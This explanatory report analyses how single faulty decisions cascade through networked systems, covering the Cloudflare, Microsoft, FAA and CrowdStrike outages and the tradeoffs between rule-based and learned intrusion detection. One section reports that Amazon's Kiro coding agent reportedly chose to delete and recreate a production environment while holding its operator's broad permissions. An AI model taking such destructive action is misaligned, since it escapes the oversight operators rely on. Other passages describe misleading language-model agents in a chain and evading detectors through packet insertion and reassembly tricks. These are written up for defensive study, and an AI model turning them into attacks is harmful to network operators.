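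An operator can make approval more useful by showing the reviewer the original log entry next to the diagnosis, with any text from outsiders marked. The reviewer can then check the claimed cause against a source that the attacker can't write to, such as the software maker's documentation. Pandey and Bhujang recommend similar checks on decisions to do nothing. They would require the model to cite the fields behind any verdict that an event is harmless, and would let it recommend no response only if software can verify the evidence.

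## How does one wrong decision spread through connected systems?

A misled detector does little harm unless other systems act on its output. In working networks, firewalls, controllers and repair agents may all act on it, and other systems then react to their actions. In a cascading failure, one component's failure causes others to fail because they depend on it or take over its load.

Errors spread in four main ways. One system can take another's wrong output as its input. Many systems can fail at once because they share a component, such as a configuration file. When some servers fail, their work can overload the rest. A wrong decision can also change the data a model later learns from, so the error persists after its original cause is gone. Only the last requires a learned component. AI played no part in two large outages in November 2026, according to the organisations involved.

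### Outputs that become inputs

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) describes problems that Google engineers met when they ran learned models for years. One is the "undeclared consumer", a team that starts using the output of another team's model from a log or shared file without telling anyone. The team that owns the model then can't know what it will break when it changes the model.

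Correcting an error in one component can make a network less secure if another component was configured around that error. For example, a detector might score how suspicious each address is from 0 to 1 but, because of a calibration error, score every address 0.2 too high. Another team notices that ordinary addresses score up to 0.7 and sets a firewall to block anything above 0.8. When the detector's team fixes the error, an attacker's score falls from 0.95 to 0.75, and the firewall no longer blocks the attacker.

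An undeclared consumer, meaning a system that uses the detector's output without its makers' knowledge, also gives an attacker more to gain from misleading the detector. The detector's makers may have accepted a certain rate of false alerts because analysts read each alert before acting. If a firewall uses the same scores to block addresses automatically, anyone who can raise the score of a competitor's address can cut that competitor off.

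People can also be part of such a chain. Amazon's retail website had several outages within a week in March 2026, only one of which, Amazon says, involved an AI tool. By Amazon's account, that outage happened after an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the company's systems let the mistake have a broader impact than it should have.

The press account differs. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document, and the first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a months-long pattern of incidents. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports that Amazon also planned to make senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior staff. Amazon denies this and says that none of the incidents involved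 AI-written code.

### Why several checks can fail together

A repair might pass through three machine-learning stages that detect the fault, diagnose it and choose the remedy. If each stage is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right about 97% of the time (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.970). The system would then mishandle about 30 of every 1,000 faults, compared with 10 for a single stage.

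The errors are rarely independent. Engineers usually measure a stage's 99% accuracy on correct inputs, but a diagnosis model that receives a false alert will probably diagnose a fault that doesn't exist. The stages may also read the same telemetry. Suppose it is wrong 0.5% of the time in a way that misleads all three, and each stage makes enough errors of its own to bring its total to 1%. All three are then right 98.0% of the time, slightly more often than if their errors were independent, because they tend to be wrong on the same cases.

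But the chance that all three are wrong together rises from one in a million to about one in 200. That matters if an operator counts on later stages to catch earlier mistakes, or runs three detectors on the same traffic hoping that at least one will notice an attack. Sculley and colleagues point out that combinations of models often work well because the models' errors are uncorrelated. Improving one model can make the combination worse if its remaining errors coincide more often with those of the others.

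*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that language-model agents built on the same underlying model tend to have the same blind spots, which makes them worse at correcting each other. Agents also often lose track of the whole system's goal, so an error can pass through without anyone checking the result against that goal.

Average error rates are even less useful for predicting how the system will perform against an attacker, who looks for inputs on which the stages fail. Traffic that evades one detector often evades another, so a second detector trained on the same data may add little protection against a deliberate attack.

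### Cloudflare: one bad file on every machine

On 18 November 2025, a mistake in the data behind a machine-learning model at Cloudflare disrupted a large part of the web. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, filtering out attacks and delivering stored copies of pages. One of its products uses machine learning to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, a program that visits websites automatically. Customers write rules that block visitors based on this score.

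The model reads its list of features from a configuration file. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes with a database query and sent each new version to every machine in its network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bots (Cloudflare, 2025).

At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare changed the permissions in this database to control access more precisely. Users could now list the tables in an underlying database as well as in the default one. The query that generated the feature file selected the columns of a particular table without specifying the database, because until then it had returned results from only one. After the change, it returned the same columns from both, and the duplicates were added to the file as extra features.

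The software on each machine reserved memory for at most 200 features. The model used about 60, so the limit must have looked generous, but the bad file exceeded it. (Cloudflare describes the file as doubling in size, although a file with 60 features would have to more than triple to pass 200.)

The effect on each customer depended on its proxy, the program that passes requests between visitors and websites. Cloudflare was moving customers from an old proxy to a new one. The new proxy could not handle a file over the limit, so it crashed and visitors got an error page. The old proxy kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers whose rules used the score to block bots also blocked large numbers of real users. Customers on the old proxy whose rules didn't use the score were unaffected.

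The old proxy's failure is harder to catch than a crash. It produced a score of zero, which a customer's rule could read but could not use to distinguish "certainly a bot" from "no score available". Sculley and colleagues had warned about systems that pass plain numbers without information on how a model produced them or how others should use them.

The fault was in the process that supplied the model's configuration file, which no test of the model's accuracy would have covered. Nothing in Cloudflare's account suggests that the model itself misjudged traffic. Sculley and colleagues had recommended automatic checks of basic facts about a model's configuration, listing the number of features first. Checking that number before the file left the database would have caught the error.

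The failure also spread to Cloudflare products that had nothing to do with bots. A storage service and a login service sent their traffic through the proxy, so they failed when it did. Most customers couldn't log in to the control panel because its login page used a Cloudflare test for distinguishing people from programs, and the test wouldn't load. A customer whose rule was blocking real visitors may therefore have been unable to turn it off. Debugging software that collects information about errors also used so much processing power that it slowed the responses that got through.

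### Why it looked like an attack

The permission change reached the database servers gradually. Every five minutes, the query ran on either a changed server, which produced a bad file, or an unchanged one, which produced a good file, so the whole network failed, recovered and failed again. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), from the Cisco-owned monitoring company ThousandEyes, reports outside measurements in which the same test of the same service could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45.

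Internal errors don't usually behave like this, so Cloudflare's staff suspected a very large DDoS attack, like several that a botnet called Aisuru had recently carried out. Cloudflare's status page then went down too. It runs entirely outside the company's network, so some of the team thought an attacker was targeting both. Cloudflare later found that the status page's failure was a coincidence.

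| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare deploys the permission change |
| 11:28 | The first errors reach customers' visitors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | The storage and login services switch to an older proxy, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | Cloudflare stops producing new files and confirms that an old one works |
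| 14:30 | A good file is in place everywhere, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | The last services recover |

Identifying the file took about two hours, and replacing it took less than one more. Recovery then overloaded the control panel. From 14:40 to 15:30, so many customers tried to log in at once, and tried again when they failed, that the panel became unavailable a second time.

From 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem, ThousandEyes recorded some customers changing their address records, rather than waiting for a fix, so that visitors reached their servers directly. This restored service but removed Cloudflare's filtering and the copies of pages it stored near visitors. For the social network X, the network delay from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. Some organisations stayed away from Cloudflare for 24 hours or longer. During that time, an attacker could reach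 their servers without passing through Cloudflare's bot detection, so Cloudflare's accident may have left them less well protected.

Cloudflare announced that it would check the configuration files it generates as strictly as user input, add more switches that turn off a feature across the whole network, stop error reports from using up system resources, and review how each part of the proxy behaves when something goes wrong. The first remedy deals most directly with the cause, because Cloudflare had assumed its own software would produce a valid file, and its machines accepted the file without enough checks.

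No attacker was involved, but an intruder who gained control of the database account could have caused the same damage with one line of text. A subtler change, such as removing one feature from a file of normal size, would not have crashed anything but might have made the model worse at recognising a particular bot.

### When the survivors take over the load

Large services run on many servers so that when some fail, the others can take over. If 100 equal servers are each 80% busy, they do 80 servers' worth of work. If 14 of them fail, the other 86 run at 80/86, or 93% of their capacity. If traffic then grows by 10%, they need to run at 88/86, or 102%.

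Neither change would have caused an overload by itself. With all 100 servers working, 10% more traffic would take them only to 88%. In general, if the servers normally run at a share u of their capacity, traffic grows by a share g and a share f of the servers is out of service, the rest run at

u(1 + g) / (1 − f)

When load exceeds 100% of capacity, requests pile up until a server stops responding. Its share of the work moves to the other servers, so the next one fails sooner. With 80 servers left, they would have to run at 110% of capacity, and with 44 left, at 200%.

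Recovery is slow for the same reason. If only 20 servers are still running and engineers restart ten more, those 30 receive 88 servers' worth of work, nearly three times their capacity, and are likely to fail again. Engineers have to hold traffic back, or prepare a large group of servers and return them to service together.

Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 followed this pattern. It began in the gateway servers that pass traffic to Microsoft 365 services such as Outlook email. ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, gives three causes. A software fix that Microsoft began installing in July contained a defect that made servers stop responding under certain loads. About 15 hours before the outage, the Teams chat service moved its traffic to this gateway from a second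 one as a routine precaution. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was also out of service because of an unrelated problem the day before.

Lamanna says that the gateway had enough spare capacity to manage without the missing servers, and that the defect had caused no trouble for more than three months. Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because they used a different mix of traffic and mostly weaker machines, while the defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Together, the missing servers and the defect caused the failure at the busiest time of day in the United States. Lamanna doesn't say how busy the servers were, and the defect may have made them stop responding well below their full capacity.

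Software then redirected requests from the failed servers to the healthy ones. Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026) reports that this normally keeps a service running, but here it made the failure worse. A healthy server was the right destination for any single request, but each redirection added to the overload on the group as a whole.

More than 80% of the gateway's servers stopped responding in less than two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. A separate fault disabled the barriers between groups of servers that should have contained the failure. When engineers restarted servers, they received so much waiting traffic that they stopped responding again. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes and that hundreds of British hospitals, doctors'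 surgeries and community health services had problems.

As at Cloudflare, the symptoms were misleading at first. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), Microsoft did not establish until 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, that the problem was too few servers and not a spike in traffic. A team that suspects a spike looks for its source instead of repairing servers.

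Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI as causes. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) lists Microsoft's planned remedies, which include smaller failure zones, separate shares of gateway capacity and a change in how Teams responds to failures. All of these limit how much load can move at once.

An attacker could try to start such a cascade by removing healthy servers from service, for example with the false telemetry that makes a defence agent isolate them. In the group of 100 servers, the attacker would need to remove 21 on an ordinary day but only 13 on a day with 10% more traffic. Limiting how many machines an agent may isolate within an hour would prevent this. Sculley and colleagues recommend such limits for any learned system that acts in the real world, with an alert to staff when the system reaches one.

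### The flood in the air traffic network

The day after Microsoft's outage began, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flight departures across the country for about four and a half hours. The cause was a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, which connected older parts of the FAA's network to newer ones.

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford described the events to Congress on 1 December, as reported in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. A technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried and failed to install the router in October. He tried again on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the fibre-optic line he was connecting prevented the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the installation through, and the router flooded the rest of the network with messages over a backup copper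 line.

The flood brought about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to WPXI (2026). Only 200 to 250 attempts a second were enough to make the older equipment unstable. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that controllers at 17 of the 22 regional centres intermittently lost radar and radio signals, at times on both primary and backup lines. The backup lines offered limited protection because they relied on the same network as the primary lines, much as the three stages relied on the same telemetry.

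The companies disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre, and says it has asked the manufacturer to modify the software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new router, says that the device worked as the installer had configured it and that nobody has asked for a change. Bedford's account is based on a preliminary analysis. The FAA had installed the same device at least 68 times without a problem, so neither side can identify an obvious defect that testing should have found.

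Bedford said on 14 November that there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). The FAA stabilised the network by blocking El Dorado and a second site in Texas where data also looked inconsistent. It then turned off broadcasting on the new routers.

Both November incidents started with people and ordinary software, and they spread further than any documented failure of a learned network component. Like the Cloudflare outage, they also raised suspicions of a cyberattack. CityNews' *Could everything be broken?* (2026) reports that stranded travellers wondered about one, while the FAA and Microsoft both said they had found no sign of it. An attacker who wanted to go unnoticed might benefit if staff mistook a deliberate failure for another accident.

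### An agent that deleted what it was meant to fix

The clearest reported case of an AI agent disrupting a cloud provider's own service is much smaller. In December 2025, a cost-reporting tool at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, stopped working in one region. In February 2026, the Financial Times attributed the failure to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Amazon objected to that account.

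According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, an AWS AI coding tool, change a system, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the Financial Times also reported that the agent had the same permissions as its operator, and that the engineers didn't need the usual approval from a second person.

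Amazon calls the event user error. It says someone had misconfigured an access role, any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and no customer contacted the company about it. The engineer had broader permissions than expected. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. AWS later made peer review mandatory for access to working systems.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since both have an AI tool involved in the change and an engineer with too much access. The misconfigured role explains how the agent was able to delete the environment, but Amazon's reply doesn't address why it reportedly decided to. Amazon has an interest in protecting a product it sells, while the Financial Times relied on unnamed sources. The newspaper also counted a second incident as an AWS outage, but an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that it took place elsewhere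 in Amazon.

On either account, the damage was limited to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they are spending. Amazon says that computing, storage, databases and its hundreds of other services continued to work. If the same deletion had happened in a system that others depend on to run, such as the database behind Cloudflare's feature file, the damage could have spread widely. An operator deciding what an agent may change therefore has to consider what depends on each system, as well as how reliable the agent is.

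### Decisions that shape the next data

Incidents like these end when engineers restore the service. An error can last longer if a model learns from data that its own decisions have affected. Sculley and colleagues call this a direct feedback loop.

A routing model might send traffic over whichever of two paths it predicts will be faster, and learn only from the path it uses. If path A takes 30 milliseconds and path B takes 20, the model uses B. If a fault then raises the delay on B to 50 milliseconds, the model switches to A. When the fault ends a minute later, the model keeps using the slower path because it no longer gets measurements from B. An attacker who can delay traffic on B for that minute can therefore keep traffic on the slower path until someone intervenes.

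Sculley and colleagues suggest adding some randomness. If the model sends 1% of its traffic over the path it ranks lower, the resulting measurements will soon show that B has recovered, but that 1% will get slower service when the ranking was right. This remedy is harder to accept for an IDS that blocks traffic. The system gets no data on whether the connections it blocked were harmless, and letting 1% of them through would admit some real attacks. An operator could instead send them to an isolated copy of the service.

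Outages can also put false records into the data used to train other models. A Cloudflare customer on the old proxy who stored bot scores to train a fraud detector would have collected about three hours of data in which every visitor scored zero. If the customer didn't remove those hours, the new detector might learn that ordinary buyers look like bots.

Sculley and colleagues consider hidden feedback loops more difficult than direct ones. Hidden loops arise when two systems with no direct connection influence each other through the outside world. In their example, two investment companies each run a stock-market model, and a bug in one model changes what the other buys and sells.

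Network controllers can disturb each other in the same way. If two links carry 60 and 40 Gbps, a controller acting alone can balance them at 50 each by moving 10 Gbps from the first to the second. But if a second controller reads the same measurements at the same time and does the same, the links end up carrying 40 and 60. In the next round, both controllers move 10 Gbps back, and the traffic keeps swinging between the links indefinitely.

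With three such controllers, the swings grow. The links carry 60 and 40 Gbps, then 30 and 70, then 90 and 10. An attacker might need only one burst of traffic to start the swings, because the controllers keep them going after the burst ends.

Engineers can prevent this problem by making each controller cautious. If each one makes only half of its calculated correction, two controllers balance the links in one step, and with three the swings die out. Training a policy alone in a simulator doesn't reward such caution. Tests of a single controller don't reveal the problem either. The congestion-control tests by Chen and colleagues, for example, had no other users on the link. A fixed order of priority between controllers, or a rule that only one may change a given setting, also works, but somebody has to know that the controllers affect the same traffic, and perhaps nobody does when two companies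 run them.

### Has anyone set off a chain on purpose?

Most experiments on chains of learned decisions use teams of language-model agents doing general office or research tasks. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), an attacker misled a "worker" agent, which reported its conclusion to a second agent, the aggregator. The aggregator received neither the attacker's text nor the original source. The study tested five aggregators from three AI laboratories on 150 to 180 items each. When the worker accepted the error, the aggregator passed it on in 751 of 757 cases.

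The 99% rate is partly a result of the design, because the aggregator had nothing to compare the report with. When the researchers gave it the source, its errors fell to zero, even though the attacker still misled the workers as often as before. In another test, with 40 items for each version, errors fell from 15 to 3 when a checker made the worker quote the original record. They fell to 1 when the checker received only a warning that the stored data might be unreliable. The difference between 3 and 1 is too small to show which version works better.

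Errors don't always persist through a chain of agents. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), language models revised each other's answers. Over chains of three agents, the score for unsupported claims fell by about a third, from 0.422 to 0.272, although the answers also lost a little quality at each step. There was no attacker, and the agents could recognise some of the mistakes from their general knowledge. General knowledge doesn't help an agent recognise a false error rate for a particular router, so network telemetry probably resembles the first experiment more than this one.

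*From Spark to Fire* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 records of agent teams, which found 14 ways they fail without any attacker, often because of vague instructions or poor delegation. Chaining agents often improved reliability only slightly. *CASPIAN* (2026) lists three factors that earlier work found to spread failures through a whole team: errors that grow as agents repeat them, the pattern of connections between agents, and a tendency to keep a conclusion the team has already reached.

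Experiments on radio networks are closer to the subject but involve shorter chains. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes earlier studies in which a hostile xApp altered data it shared with other applications. An application that classifies radio interference then became much less accurate, and the network's throughput and capacity fell. This was a real cascade from false data to worse service, but only one learned component in it made a wrong decision. The attack in *Rogue Cell* (2025) targets an application that decides which cell serves each phone, and the paper's table of earlier attacks lists each by the single application or controller it affects. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) warns that misled applications could even cause network outages, but this is a prediction, not a measured result.

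No published experiment seems to have misled a learned detector with real traffic and then followed the error through a learned controller and a repair agent to the effect on users. The GhostJacking laboratory demonstration covered two stages, a misled monitoring agent and a coding agent that relied on it, but didn't measure how far the damage would have spread. Estimates of the size of such a cascade have to rely on arithmetic like the examples above and on accidents like Cloudflare's, where nobody was trying to make the damage worse.

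## Are rule-based systems safer?

Hand-written rules avoid some of the problems described so far. An outsider can't change a fixed signature by sending traffic, and an engineer can read the condition that triggered an alert. But attackers could evade rule-based detectors long before neural networks were common in network security, and faulty rules have caused large outages without any attacker.

### Two readings of the same packets

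Many IDSs examine copies of traffic sent to other computers, so they have to predict what the receiving computer will do with each packet. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) showed that an attacker can make this prediction fail.

Suppose a signature searches for the word ATTACK, and the attacker sends it one letter per packet. After the first T, the attacker adds a packet containing an X. Every packet carries a limit on how many routers may forward it, and the attacker sets this limit so that the extra packet reaches the IDS but expires before it reaches the server. The IDS assembles ATXTACK, which doesn't match the signature, while the server receives ATTACK. Ptacek and Newsham call this insertion. They reserve "evasion" for the opposite case, in which the IDS discards a packet that the server accepts and so misses a letter. Researchers who study learned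 models use "evasion" more broadly, to cover both.

Computers also differ in how they handle overlapping data. A sender may split a message into numbered pieces, and two pieces can cover the same positions with different content. Suppose an attacker sends AT00CK and then a piece containing TA that covers the two zeros. A server that keeps the newer data reads ATTACK, while an IDS that keeps the older data reads AT00CK. In 1998, Windows NT always kept the older data, while Linux kept the newer data in some cases.

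Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular intrusion-detection products with packets that imitated a known attack on web servers. All four recognised the attack in ordinary packets, but none did once the packets had been split into fragments, which the internet protocol (IP) allows. An attacker could therefore have evaded all four by fragmenting every packet.

Products have improved since then, but the problem remains. *Overlapping data in network protocols* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used detectors against four families of operating systems. For each of nine kinds of overlap, it checked whether the detector and the operating system assembled the same data. The table shows how often the two differed for IPv4, IPv6 and TCP.

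| Detector | IPv4 | IPv6 | TCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suricata | 22% | 25% | 3% |
| Snort | 11% | 17% | 3% |
| Zeek | 25% | 78% | 31% |

Snort and Suricata let the operator choose a set of reassembly rules for each protected machine, while Zeek uses one set for all. Snort still reassembles some IPv4 and IPv6 data differently from the machines it protects, which lets an attacker feed it false data, for instance to cause false alarms, but not hide an attack. The tests covered only the case where the operator has chosen the right rules for every machine. Choosing them is difficult in a network with hundreds of machines and changing addresses.

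*Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) then tested three overlapping pieces of data instead of two. Detectors apply their rules for pairs to this case, but those rules predicted the behaviour of only 25 of 61 protocol implementations.

The IDS makes these mistakes before it applies any signature, so a learned model that reads the same reassembled text would inherit them. A model that works on flow summaries doesn't read the text, but an attacker could change the packet counts and timings in those summaries without affecting the victim, by sending packets that expire before reaching it. This would remove one of the main difficulties of altering real traffic.

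### Attacks that no rule covers

Signatures for new exploits arrive late, so an attacker doesn't have to disguise a new exploit at first. Attackers can also install an open-source detector such as Snort, load its published rules and test an attack in private. Unlike a surrogate model, this copy can be exact, except for the operator's own settings and additions.

Fixed thresholds are especially easy to work around. If a rule raises an alarm at ten failed logins a minute from one address, an attacker can make nine a minute, or 12,960 a day. With 100 infected machines, the attacker can make almost 1.3 million guesses a day.

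Reading a rule doesn't always help an attacker, though. A good signature describes something the attack needs, such as a field too long for the vulnerable program. An attacker who shortens the field gets past the rule but no longer triggers the flaw. Signatures that look for a file name, an address or a fixed piece of text are weaker because the attacker can usually change these without affecting the attack.

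### Overloading a detector and misusing its blocks

An attacker can also send traffic that makes a rule very slow to evaluate. Suppose a rule requires four pieces of text, A, B, C and D, in that order. The attacker sends a packet with 20 copies of A, then 20 of B and 20 of C, but no D. A simple matching program tries every combination of A, B and C before it stops, so it searches for D 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 times. With 100 copies of each, it would search a million times.

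Smith, Estan and Jha (2006), in *Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS*, built such packets for Snort. The worst took up to 1.5 million times as long to inspect as harmless ones. One packet every three seconds was enough to keep Snort disabled while hundreds of intrusions could enter the network unnoticed. About 8% of the more than 3,800 rules they examined were vulnerable to some degree.

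They fixed this by making the program remember which searches had already failed. In the example, it would then search for D only 20 times, once after each C. The fix kept the inspection time for attack packets within ten times that of harmless ones, without changing what the rules detect. Snort's developers adopted it.

Other parts of a detector can have similar weaknesses. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (2003) describes an attack on the Bro detector, now called Zeek, that needed less bandwidth than a dial-up modem provides. The attack exploited hash tables, which normally find records quickly by spreading them over many slots. The attacker chose inputs that all landed in the same slot, so each search became slow.

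A typical neural network does the same number of calculations for every flow, so the model itself doesn't have this weakness. The software that collects its features might, if it stores statistics for each connection in a similar table. Language models, however, take longer to process longer text.

Ptacek and Newsham also warned about detectors that block addresses automatically. Some attacks need no reply from the victim, so an attacker can send them with a false source address. If that address belongs to the servers that translate website names into network addresses, the detector may cut its own network off from them. This can happen even when the detector's rule works as its author intended, because the detector can't verify the source address.

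### Cloudflare's costly pattern

On 2 July 2019, one firewall rule took down Cloudflare's web service worldwide for 27 minutes. In *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, Cloudflare's Graham-Cumming (2019) explains that the rule was part of an update to improve cross-site scripting detection. The rule contained a regular expression, a compact description of a text pattern.

One part of the pattern matched any text, followed by any text, followed by an equals sign. Text can be divided between the two "any text" parts in many ways, and Cloudflare's software tried them one after another. For a simplified version of the pattern, Graham-Cumming counts 23 steps to match a three-character text and 555 to match a 22-character one. When the pattern also required a semicolon, which the text didn't contain, the 22-character text took 5,353 steps. Smith and colleagues had caused this kind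 of delay deliberately, but at Cloudflare ordinary web traffic caused it.

Cloudflare released the rule at 13:42 UTC through a system that usually reaches every machine in under three seconds. The rule was in a test mode that doesn't block anything, but the machines still had to evaluate it. Their processors reached almost full load, and visitors to Cloudflare customers' websites received error pages. Staff first suspected a new kind of attack, as they did in the 2025 outage.

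By 14:00 Cloudflare's engineers had identified the firewall as the cause, but they had trouble logging in to switch it off because the login service depended on the failing network. They switched it off at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal two minutes later. The firewall stayed off until 14:52, so customers' websites ran without its protection for 45 minutes, although Cloudflare's other defences kept running.

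Graham-Cumming lists 11 contributing causes. Weeks earlier, engineers trying to reduce the firewall's processor use had accidentally removed a safeguard against excessive use. Automatic tests checked whether the rules blocked the right requests, but not how much processing they needed. Cloudflare released its other software in stages, starting with a site that only its employees used, but it sent firewall rules everywhere at once to respond quickly to new threats. It released this rule the same way, although the rule wasn't urgent.

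### CrowdStrike's missing value

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty file that made Windows computers restart repeatedly. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* puts the number of affected computers at more than 8 million. The file contained patterns that CrowdStrike's engineers had written to detect suspicious behaviour. These rules were separate from the product's AI models, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

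The definition for this type of rule listed 21 input values, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. CrowdStrike had introduced the mismatch in February. It caused no trouble then because all the earlier rules accepted anything as the 21st value, so the software never had to read it. One of the two rules released on 19 July required a specific 21st value. The software tried to read the missing value from memory beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

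A checking program had approved the new rules because it relied on the definition with 21 values. CrowdStrike's automated tests didn't expose the error either, because all the rules they used accepted any value in that position. The company then added a check on the number of values, tests for every field and a staged release for each new rule. It also gave customers more control over when they receive such updates.

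CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of the affected product's Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update. A rule may take minutes to correct, but a computer that crashes whenever it starts may be unable to download the correction.

CrowdStrike shipped its learned models in full software releases, which went through extensive certification tests. It sent these rules separately so that it could respond to new threats without changing the software. In this product, the rules therefore reached customers' computers faster and with less testing than the models did.

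### What rule updates share with learned components

Cloudflare and CrowdStrike released rules quickly because attackers move quickly. The same pressure applies to model updates and contributed to Cloudflare's 2025 outage, which began with a file for a learned model. In all three incidents, machines accepted data from their own supplier without a basic check. Cloudflare could have measured the pattern's processing time in 2019 and counted the features in 2025, and CrowdStrike could have counted the input values. None of these checks requires understanding how a model makes decisions.

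After its 2019 outage, Cloudflare inspected all 3,868 firewall rules for patterns like the one that had caused it. CrowdStrike likewise confirmed that no other type of rule had the wrong number of values. Engineers who discover that a neural network misjudges one attack can't search its weights for every similar mistake. They can test more examples, but finding no further errors doesn't prove that there are none.

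The rule failures were also obvious because websites and computers stopped working. But rules, like models, can miss an intrusion without anyone noticing, for instance when an IDS and a server assemble different data from the same packets.

### Rules and learned models compared

The table compares typical systems. "Reasoning" means that the entry follows from how the systems work and not from a test.

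| Point of comparison | Hand-written rules | Learned models | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding new attacks | Usually miss them until someone writes a rule | Can flag some, especially variants of known attacks | Reasoning; Cisco's claims for SnortML |
| False alarms | Few, if the signatures are specific | Often more, especially in anomaly detection | Axelsson's comparison of detectors that are now obsolete |
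| Ease of evasion | Easy if the attacker can read the rule and change what it looks for, or if the IDS misreads packets | Easy in many laboratory tests, harder with real traffic and little knowledge | Aubard and colleagues for rules; Han and colleagues for models |
| Exposure to poisoning | Low, unless software writes the rules from live traffic | High if the model learns from live traffic | Chung and Mok for rules; Kloft and Laskov for models |
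| Explaining a decision | An engineer can read the condition that matched | Usually difficult for neural networks | Reasoning |
| Time to repair an error | Often short once engineers find the rule | Longer if the model needs new data and retraining | Graham-Cumming for rules; reasoning for models |
| Behaviour as the network changes | Stay the same until someone updates them | Become outdated, but can adapt through retraining | Aubard and colleagues for rules; elShehaby and Matrawy for models |

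Restoring an older version can be quick for both rule-based and machine-learning systems. Correcting one mistake without causing others is harder. An engineer can add an exception to one rule and leave the rest unchanged, but retraining a model to correct one misclassification can change how it classifies unrelated traffic.

Rules don't adapt by themselves, so they need a lot of maintenance. Cloudflare handled 476 change requests for its firewall rules in the 60 days before its 2019 report, or about one every three hours. Unmaintained rules can become wrong without any visible change. Snort and Suricata, for example, based their reassembly rules on research from 2005 and 2007, but Windows and Linux have since changed how they handle overlapping IPv4 data.

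Few studies run rules and learned models on the same traffic. *Performance Comparison of Intrusion Detection Systems and Application of Machine Learning* (2017) compares Snort and Suricata, both rule-based, at 10 gigabits per second, then adds machine learning to Snort to reduce false alarms. The aim was to improve accuracy, not resistance to an attacker who adapts to the detector. Chen and colleagues tested learned and hand-designed controllers under the same hostile conditions, but those controllers manage congestion rather than detect intrusions.

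The table's evasion row doesn't show whether rule-based or machine-learning detectors are easier to evade. Answering that would take a test in which one attacker has the same time, access and knowledge against both.

### Combining rules and models

Many systems use both rules and machine-learning models, and how they combine them determines which weaknesses remain. The network from the first section has a million flows a day, 10 of them malicious. Suppose the rules detect 70% of attacks and wrongly flag 1 in 100,000 harmless flows, while a model detects 90% and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the daily averages are as follows.

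| Arrangement | Attacks detected | False alerts | What the attacker has to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 7 | 10 | The rules |
| Model alone | 9 | 1,000 | The model |
| Alert if either flags the flow | 9.7 | 1,010 | Both |
| Alert only if both flag it | 6.3 | 0.01 | Either one |

SnortML runs in parallel with Cisco's signatures, much like a system in which either the model or the rules can raise an alert. Such a system detects the most attacks but also combines the false alarms of both parts. Requiring both to agree almost eliminates false alarms, but the system then misses every new attack that has no signature, and an attacker who evades the model no longer has to evade the rules. A model that closes alerts raised by rules has the same weakness, and real attacks disappeared from the analysts' queue this way in the language-model triage test.

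The errors of the rules and the model may not be independent, as with the three-stage repair in the previous section. If both tend to miss the same attacks, running them in parallel detects fewer than 9.7 attacks. If both tend to wrongly flag the same harmless flows, requiring agreement produces more false alerts than the table shows.

In another common design, a model produces a score and a rule decides what to do with it. Cloudflare's customers use its bot scores this way. An operator can change the rule in seconds, for example by raising the blocking threshold from 0.8 to 0.9. But the rule explains only the last step of the decision, so an engineer can see that a visitor scored 0.93 without knowing why. Anyone who can evade or poison the model can also control the action, because the rule depends only on the score.

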